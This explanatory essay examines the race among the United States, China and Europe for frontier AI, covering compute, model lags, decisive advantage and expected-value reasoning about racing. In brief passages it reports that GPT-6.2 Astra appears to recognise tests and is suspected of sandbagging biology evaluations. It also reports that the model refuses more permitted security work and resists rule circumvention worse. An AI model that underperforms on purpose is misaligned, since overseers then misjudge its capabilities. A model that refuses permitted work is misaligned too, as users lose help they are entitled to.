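# The race for frontier AI among the United States, China and Europe before its feared capability exists

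## What is being raced for, and where the three parties stand

The United States, China and Europe are competing over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late November 2026 these included Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from its rival OpenAI. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-5 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in August 2025 but would not count as one now. Governments care about these models partly for what they already do, but much of the spending and alarm concerns a capability that nobody has yet built and that could let its first owner dictate to everyone else.

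Many people expect the feared capability to come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. An example would be a single system that could both do a tax lawyer's work and debug a chip design. The term has no agreed test. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the start of an AGI era, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 did not expect an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks until 2047, though estimates have come down fast since.

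Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice, in the comparison Rendall and colleagues use. A system that did a decade of a whole country's scientific work in a few weeks would qualify. (US officials in 2026 also use the word for AI in general, so its appearance in a speech need not mean anything so drastic.)

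Strategists worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. An AI that could find and destroy all of an adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers might confer one, because the adversary's nuclear deterrent would stop working. The feared capability is any AI that would have an effect of that size, which might turn out to be superintelligence or something narrower.

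Two older terms describe how states behave around such a prospect. An arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by rivals responding to each other, as when Britain and Germany built battleships before 1914. People dispute whether the label fits AI, where companies selling software do most of the building. A security dilemma arises when what one state does to be safe makes another less safe. A current example involves Anthropic's Mythos model, which found software flaws that the best human experts had missed, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). An American agency that uses such a model to repair its own networks also holds a tool for breaking into Chinese ones, and Beijing has no good way to tell which use Washington intends.

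### What exists, and what people still only expect

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capability in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement. The top grade is Critical, followed by High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models of summer 2026 reached Critical in cybersecurity or High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity that September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models are at Critical in cybersecurity and that Astra, the larger of the two, is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for self-improvement.

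The cyber grade is based on tests with real software. OpenAI tested its models on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra made the target computer run the attacker's instructions in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. However, no model breached a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

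It is a little harder to say how far this capability has spread. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI began selling to the general public capabilities comparable to those it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. Customers get somewhat less than that suggests, because OpenAI also made the new models refuse more requests by default, which leaves them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But the refusals don't remove the capability, and in early tests the new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules.

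The self-improvement grade concerns AI that does part of a laboratory's own research. OpenAI's tests include asking the model to diagnose a failed experiment from its code and logs, write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip, and cut the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi calls the gain on the training test a huge jump, but does not think the tests are enough for a great picture. Each is a bounded task that OpenAI has set and can score. Before widening Astra's internal use, the company also built a system called Control Room, which monitors the models and can stop them.

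People still only expect AI research to run without human supervisors. In that scenario, AI systems improve the software and hardware of AI, and the improved systems do the next round of research better and faster, until progress is too fast for humans to direct. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. They also report the main doubt, that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories believe that performance will keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. If they are right, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, superintelligence could be three to five years off. Other researchers are more sceptical.

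The definition of the feared capability therefore keeps changing, and parts of the capability have begun to arrive. If the danger had been defined in July 2026 as a model at OpenAI's top cyber grade, it would have arrived by September, yet no state had gained a decisive advantage from it. Attention has since shifted to self-improvement, which could also arrive without giving any state a decisive advantage. It could also give one state such an advantage, and the tests may not provide much warning. OpenAI assigns the grades itself, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested. thezvi suspects that it underperformed on the biology evaluations for that reason. If a developer is unsure what its own model can do, foreign governments will be even less sure.

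### The three parties compared

Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is the easiest input to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The American share of each year's new capacity grew from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. The total computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a rival with a constant share falls further behind in absolute terms.

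These shares have some weaknesses. A chip's location does not settle who uses it, since Chinese laboratories have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, a practice that Washington has recently restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, more than double the ratio that Epoch AI's shares imply. An older pair of figures, three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China, comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of computing clusters and is not directly comparable with the newer ones. Europe's share is the least certain, because Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a figure of roughly 5%, which covers Norway and the United Kingdom as well as the European Union.

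Models are usually compared on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In late November, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points, though a recent change of method accounts for some of that gap. Estimates of China's lag range from about six to nine months. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*, Europe has one model among the world's 64 best, Large 4 from the French start-up Mistral, which is about a year behind its American competitors.

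Money is harder to compare because the published figures count different things. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a market-news site, puts American private AI investment in 2025 at 23 times the Chinese figure, but this leaves out whatever the Chinese state spends. The article also cites Goldman Sachs projections for capital spending in 2026, which put the ratio at only about 7.5 to one, close to the ratio in chips. Europe's headline figure is for a public plan, which Traders Union's *Europe at 5 percent of global AI compute while U.S. dominates* puts at $230bn over several years, while American technology firms spent more than $400bn in 2025 alone.

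All three parties depend on others for chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China's main domestic supplier is Huawei. Europe's strength is earlier in the supply chain, where the Dutch firm ASML dominates production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chipmaking requires.

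| | United States | China | Europe | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute | 72% of capacity added since 2022; 78% in the first half of 2026 | About 10% since 2022, including chips China makes itself | Roughly 5% (assumption) | Epoch AI, October 2026; Banyan Hill; Europe 2031 |
| Leading model | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 points | Mistral Large 4: similar to GPT-5 of August 2025 | Tom's Hardware, November 2026; European Council on Foreign Relations, on a model of October 2026 |
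| AI investment | $285.9bn private in 2025; $764bn capital spending projected for 2026 | $12.4bn private in 2025; $102bn capital spending projected for 2026 | EU plan of about $230bn over several years | Heffernan, October 2026; Traders Union |
| R&D in all fields, 2024 | About $1trn | About $1trn | $612bn (EU) | European Council on Foreign Relations |
| Chip supply | Designs most leading chips; relies on TSMC to make them | Huawei: under 4% of Nvidia's output of compute in 2026 | ASML's lithography machines; buys few AI chips | Stanford HAI, 2026; Epoch AI, September 2026; European Council on Foreign Relations |
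| Talent | Attracts the most talented researchers | Trains close to half of top-tier researchers | No figure on the same basis | Segal, on 2024–25 |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Alina Polyakova, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's domestic demand in the same year. Both forecasts could be right, because the first compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output and the second compares it with Chinese demand.

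The ranking is different again when measured by use. On OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send work to many different models, models from Chinese laboratories produced 73% of the text in the week to 3 December 2026 and American ones 19%. But American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The OpenRouter figure covers only one platform's customers, many of whom may be looking for a low price, and is weak evidence of who could build the feared capability first. Compute and the best model matter more for that, and the United States leads on both.

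### Who acts

In the United States, the competitors are private firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Washington put about $3.3bn into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI had passed $109bn in 2024, as Segal notes. The government's role is mostly to remove obstacles, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 prioritises frontier innovation, energy and infrastructure, and supply chains. The government and the few companies in the race need each other but do not always agree. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

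China's firms and state act together, with the state setting the direction. A 2017 national plan called for the country to catch up with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The companies carrying it out include giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three frontier champions, while China has a changing group of dozens. Most of the Chinese companies release their best work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This makes the models popular but earns little. China's six leading AI firms take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Segal concedes that the interests of the companies and the state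 do not always overlap, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command.

Europe has no single actor of this kind. The European Commission works mainly through rules and programmes, such as the AI Act and a Tech Sovereignty Package that favours open-source AI. Polyakova argues that such initiatives are well-meant but hold back European innovation. Much of the building happens in particular member states. Europe 2031 projects that European AI data centres will reach around 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, when France would own 37% of the total. Few firms could use that capacity for a frontier model. Some people imagine the European Union catching up by spending roughly €800bn over three years. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, the economics writer Keynes compares this idea to her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. The United Kingdom, which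 is outside the Union, acts separately, notably through its AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra and placed it at the frontier for cyber capability.

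## What a lead is expected to bring, and how long it would last

The best-known argument that a lead in AI could become dominance over every rival comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that the outcome depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at about the same time and none will dominate. If it takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months could finish before any other had started.

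Bostrom expected the winner's AI to be far better than people at research, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and thought its owner could use those skills to stop the other projects from finishing. He accepted that an owner might choose not to. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to take over the world, but rivals would be unwise to count on such restraint.

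The argument works only if the lead grows faster than followers can close it and then gives the leader power over other states. AI research that speeds itself up is supposed to widen the lead, and the power is supposed to come from cyberattacks, neutralising nuclear forces and faster economic growth.

### Research that speeds itself up

In most technologies a lead shrinks as others learn from the leader, but in an intelligence explosion it could grow, because the laboratory with the best model would also make the fastest progress. Software would presumably improve before hardware, since a laboratory can adopt a better algorithm in days, while a chip factory takes years to build.

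AI would have to do nearly all of the research for this to work, because otherwise the work left to humans would limit the pace. The improvements would also have to keep coming. Rendall and colleagues rank *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, among the strongest replies. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. A laboratory might then need ever more AI researchers just to keep progress steady, and they would also need chips to run their experiments.

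The evidence so far is thin. GPT-6.2 Astra's High grade for self-improvement is based on bounded tasks, and a model can do well on those without making a whole laboratory much faster. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, but they were judging a situation nobody has seen. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may already be widening because American firms use AI to develop their next models. It cites large gains by two American models in April 2026, but more chips or better data could also explain those.

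If the loop does start, it would probably hurt Europe most. Segal thinks that self-improving systems, combined with enormous needs for energy, computing power and capital, would keep middle powers from ever catching up.

### Cyberattack

A lead in hacking would bring power over a rival if the leader's AI could break into the systems that matter most, do so faster than the rival could repair them, and cause lasting damage. The evidence for the break-in is stronger than the evidence for any of the other routes. In 2023, AI models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks, and in 2025 they could do tasks that usually need ten years' experience, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also tests models in simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. However,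 unlike a military network, these simulated networks have no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra, as we saw, did not breach a fully protected target.

The capability also spreads quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Even if an American laboratory has the best hacking model in the world, its rivals can do a lot of damage with a slightly weaker one.

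In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects an AI that is much better at finding security flaws to be much better at closing them too, so two sides with similar AI might end up roughly where they began. If each suspected that the other was inside its networks, neither could be confident that a complicated military operation would work, and both might become a little less willing to start a war. But he accepts that if only one state could clear intruders out of its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting, it would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

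### Finding or intercepting nuclear weapons

AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by making it possible to destroy all the rival's weapons before launch or to intercept all those it launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chances of success, since there would be no real trials to learn from. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the readings of so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can use decoys to make it harder. If AI did make submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, and China could use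 Lake Qinghai.

Perfect defence looks even less likely, because the attacker can choose how to deliver the bomb. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences altogether. A desperate state might smuggle small devices into the enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Hacking the systems that control the weapons would work only for a time, so the state that hacked them would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he points out that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems then.

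Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot invade or make the Kim regime give up its weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the weaker side can outbid the stronger by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

If Fearon is right, I would not expect a lead in AI to let either superpower conquer the other, but it could still bring smaller gains. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A European state without nuclear weapons would have to rely on an ally's. His countermeasures take time, and the defender has to see the need for them early enough. Neither side has much direct evidence, because the only conclusive test would be a nuclear war.

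### Faster economic growth

An economy that grew several times faster than its rivals' could eventually outspend them on everything, including weapons. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without a collective decision to slow down. That would make a country rich only if computing replaced most of the labour and other inputs that growth depends on, rather than just helping people use them. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in economic data and concluded in 2021 that such an acceleration was not near, but his tests came before any of the models discussed here.

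Ideas also have to become products. In Fearon's example, an AI has a brilliant design for drone swarms, but somebody must still build the factories, make thousands of small decisions and persuade military organisations to change how they work. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends more on good government than on good models. Even then, he argues, a huge economy would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

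In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its industries. It had plenty of ordinary engineers who could use them. Japan did very well in electronics in the 1980s, but its economy did not overtake that of the United States, which was adopting computers more widely. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at producing it.

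If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier would matter less than how well hospitals, factories and small firms use the models. Segal notes that the European Union and other middle powers are hoping for something like this. But Ding's examples took decades, and they involved machines that could not install themselves or train their own operators. An AI that could do most cognitive work might spread faster. His argument also applies less to cyberattacks, because a single agency can use a new capability without waiting for the rest of the economy.

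### How quickly a rival can copy the leader

Followers in AI can copy a lot from the leader. They can distil a leading model, which means training their own model on its answers. They can also read published research, hire away staff, steal secrets or the model itself, and avoid experiments that the leader has already shown to be dead ends. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. The longer gap is within the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic believes the United States can secure.

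Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts conclude espionage would make any advantage short-lived. I think this is right about most of what laboratories have released so far, but less convincing about the scenario Bostrom had in mind. A laboratory whose AI was improving very rapidly might keep it for internal use, and rivals could not then distil its answers into their own models. They could still steal the model, but they would need chips to run it. If research depends on running huge numbers of copies, a thief with a tenth of the laboratory's chips would get much less out of it.

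### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight ones. This is a reasonable, though imperfect, substitute for comparing the United States with China, because most Chinese laboratories release their best models openly.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

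The method favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the resampled versions of the test data. When Epoch AI required the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

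*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK institute AISI, measures cyber skills separately and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. It also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, and it warns against applying the results to other skills. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

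Estimates of a lead depend heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, about two months behind, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI measured a gap of eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. In its technical paper, DeepSeek concedes a gap of three to six months.

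CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. An extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93% of the time. The two tied on one published mathematics competition, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

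This helps explain why people disagree about who is catching up even when they look at the same models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a record-low performance gap of around 3%, but a small difference in scores can hide a long lag if both models are near the top of an easy test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested in July that Kimi K3 had erased much of the American lead, partly because it placed high in a general text ranking. In later joint tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

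Some tests may also be unfair to the followers. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with a very simple set-up, while developers train their models to work inside richer software tools. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make them perform worse. I estimate the lag for released models at roughly four to eight months, though it could be longer if the American laboratories are holding back much better models.

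### When a short lag matters

A lag in months shows how long a follower needs to catch up, but not how much weaker it is in the meantime. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models of February in cyber capability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2's four-month lag therefore included an unusual amount of progress, and AISI avoids predicting when open-weight models will make the same jump.

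If a follower is six months behind and progress is steady, it always lacks the last six months of improvements, which is a nuisance for its companies but is unlikely to decide a war. If the leader's AI then starts doing the research and progress becomes ten times faster, the follower is still six months behind, but the leader makes as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

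The lag matters even more if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the leader makes one month's worth of ordinary progress in the first month, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. A follower three months behind would be seven months of ordinary progress behind when its own acceleration began, and a follower six months behind would be 63 months behind. These numbers are only illustrative, but this effect is why someone who expects an intelligence explosion can care so much about a few months that seem trivial to someone who expects steady progress.

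The leader would still have only six months to use its advantage before the follower began to accelerate too. If progress then hit a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the follower would soon catch up. Six months might be enough for a devastating cyberattack, which needs little more than software and computers, but it is very little time to build a missile shield or a fleet of submarine hunters, however good the designs are. To keep its advantage for longer, the leader would have to slow its rival down, perhaps by attacking the rival's AI programme.

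## Why a state may act before the capability is certain

A government may be right to spend heavily on a feared capability even if it thinks the capability will probably never exist, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Whether the spending makes sense depends on how likely the capability is, how much is at stake and how much the spending costs, and simple algebra shows how these combine. The numbers in the examples are illustrations, not estimates.

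### The basic rule

Let q be the chance that anyone can build the capability, G what a state gains by racing if someone can, and k what racing costs. The state pays k whatever happens but gets G only if the capability turns out to be possible, so on average racing pays if

qG > k.

If G is 50 and k is 1, a government has a reason to race whenever q is above 2%. This is true even if it is 97% sure that the feared capability will never exist.

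G is the expected gain from racing, which is usually much less than the value of being first. Suppose that being first rather than second is worth 500 to a state, and that racing raises its chance of being first from 40% to 50%. G is then 50. The 500 includes any harm the state would suffer if its rival were first, so even a government that does not want to dominate anyone could estimate a high G.

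Much of the disagreement about racing is about G. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, concludes from his view of nuclear deterrence that there is less reason to take costly or extreme measures out of fear that China will get AGI first. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that reinforce themselves from those that bring only temporary gains, in which case G would be much smaller. In the policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants examined what would happen if China reached AGI before any American firm. Their views on the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous.

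The chance q is also easy to overstate, because it is the chance that AI becomes extremely capable multiplied by the chance that such an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. If these are 60% and 10%, q is only 6%. Forecasters disagree even about the first chance. In 2025, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller, in the same volume, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. A government planning for the next decade would get a very different q from each of these forecasts. Mueller adds that for questions of war and deterrence, what leaders believe about AI matters more than how fast it is advancing, which means that two governments could race hard towards a capability that is impossible to build.

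The cost k may be lower than the spending figures suggest. Private companies pay for most American data centres, and they expect to earn money from ordinary customers even if the feared capability never arrives. When the UK government launched its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), it promised citizens "the rewards of the bet we make today", but that bet was mainly on economic growth and could pay off without superintelligence. But k should also include whatever else the money, electricity and engineers could have done.

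### Adding a catastrophe

Racing may also add a probability r of a catastrophe costing C. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it any longer. An AI that nobody can build cannot escape from anybody, so this danger, like the prize, exists only if the capability is possible. The rule becomes

q(G − rC) > k.

If G stays at 50, r is 0.1 and C is 600, the expected loss from catastrophe is 60. This is more than the prize, so no value of q can justify racing, and greater confidence that the capability is possible only makes racing look worse. If C were 300, the expected loss would be 30 and the bracket would be worth 20, so with k at 1 the state should race if q is above 5%.

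If superintelligence will probably never exist, the expected benefit of racing to build it shrinks by the same proportion as the expected danger. A strategist therefore cannot use a small q to dismiss the risk of losing control and then cite the same unlikely machine as the reason to race. Doubt about feasibility matters only in comparison with k, which the state pays in any case, so it is a good reason to save money but not to think that a race would be safe.

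The discount is equal only if the same capability brings both the prize and the catastrophe. An AI that helped terrorists design a pathogen might be disastrous without giving its owner any power over other states. An AI that only found submarines might give its owner a lot of power with little risk of loss of control. In those cases a government would need to estimate the probabilities of the prize and the catastrophe separately.

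Where one capability does bring both, the decision depends mainly on whether rC exceeds G. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the expected downsides are much worse than supporters of racing admit, and that racing is generally in nobody's interest. With G at 50 and C at 600, rC exceeds G once r passes about 8%. Nobody can measure r that precisely, so two sensible governments could easily reach opposite decisions.

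A state deciding whether to race needs to consider the risk that its own racing adds, which depends on what its rival would do otherwise. Tan (2025) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that if the rival would run the same risk anyway, the state faces that risk whether or not it races, so the risk does not affect its choice, however large the catastrophe. A state that thinks its rival is more careless might even believe that racing makes the world safer. Tan's result assumes that the rival will race regardless, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model competitors who, when the danger is high, would each prefer to stop if the other did.

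### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The rule seems to allow too much. If k is 1 and somebody claims G is 50 million, a chance of one in 50 million is enough to justify racing, and a sufficiently frightening story could justify any expense. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

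One response is to treat very small chances as zero. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this protects against the mugger. Another response is to limit how much any outcome can count. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every response has drawbacks. Suppose you can swap a certain gain for a 99.9% chance of a vastly larger one. The swap looks sensible, so you take it, and you keep taking others on similar terms. After 10,000 swaps, your chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000.

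Beckstead and Thomas consider a series of swaps that begins with a certain gain and ends with a tiny chance of an enormous one, where each swap adds a little risk and makes the possible gain much larger. They call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up the certain gain for the tiny chance. A theory that lets you stop before the end is timid, because it lets you refuse an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to accept that each swap is an improvement but deny that the last position is better than the first, which means that "better than" is not transitive.

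In ordinary life people manage to avoid both extreme timidity and recklessness. As Tomi Francis points out in a summary of the paper, it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket for tomorrow's draw.

A government can decide what to do about AI without solving the paradox of Pascal's mugging, because most of the probabilities under discussion are not tiny. Fire insurance makes sense even when the chance of a fire is far below 2%. The experts surveyed in 2023 thought highly capable AI was much more likely than that, though they were not estimating the chance that it would let one state dominate the others. If someone puts that chance at one in a million and wants to race only because domination would be so terrible,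 their reasoning is much closer to Pascal's mugging.

Huge stakes are also a reason not to race. If a strategist may count the whole future of the free world in G, a critic may count human extinction in C. With G at 50 and C at a million, racing is a mistake as soon as it adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. Anyone who relies on tiny chances of enormous outcomes has to include all of them, and it is then very hard to say whether they favor racing.

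Asteroids, engineered plagues and solar storms also carry a small probability of enormous losses, and a government cannot spend without limit on all of them. It has to decide where each extra billion does the most good, and a large G alone does not show that the money should go to frontier AI.

I therefore reject the objection as a general case against preparing for AI, but it is a good reason to distrust any argument that relies entirely on the size of the stakes.

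### Waiting for proof

So far the state's only choices have been to race now or never. It could also wait until somebody shows that the capability is possible. Suppose q is 20% and G is 100. Starting now costs 10 and ensures that the state keeps pace. Starting after proof costs 15, because the state has to hurry, and the state then keeps pace with probability h.

Starting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. A state that waits spends 15, and only if the proof arrives, so waiting is worth 0.2 × (100h − 15), or 20h − 3, where h is the chance that a late start still wins the prize. Waiting is therefore better if h is above 65%. It saves 7 on average, because the state will probably never have to pay for the more expensive late start. But the prize has an expected value of 20, so a 35% chance of missing it cancels out the saving.

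The answer depends a lot on q. If q is 10%, waiting is better when h is above 15%, but if q is 50%, h has to be above 95%. So a government that becomes more confident that the capability is possible has less reason to wait, unless it is almost sure that it can catch up.

Economists have studied the same choice in business. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the firm avoids owning a factory worth less than it cost. The extra $86 is the value of keeping the option open.

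The value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Waiting has this value only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and the delay gives a chance to learn something, as the OECD explains in discussing cost-benefit analysis. But Pindyck makes an exception for a firm that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm. People who fear a decisive strategic advantage think AI is such a market.

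Irreversibility gives a state reasons both to wait and to act. The state can't recover money spent on chips that have since become outdated, and it may never be able to undo a loss of control. But if a rival's lead became decisive, falling behind would be irreversible too. A state that waits may therefore lose the option to act later, which Pindyck's firm keeps when it delays building its factory.

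The chance that a state that waited for proof could catch up depends heavily on lead times. It would need chips, electricity and people who know how to use them. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and a country whose best researchers have emigrated can't train new ones in a few months. Extra money would only partly make up for the delay, especially if other governments had seen the same proof and were trying to buy the same chips.

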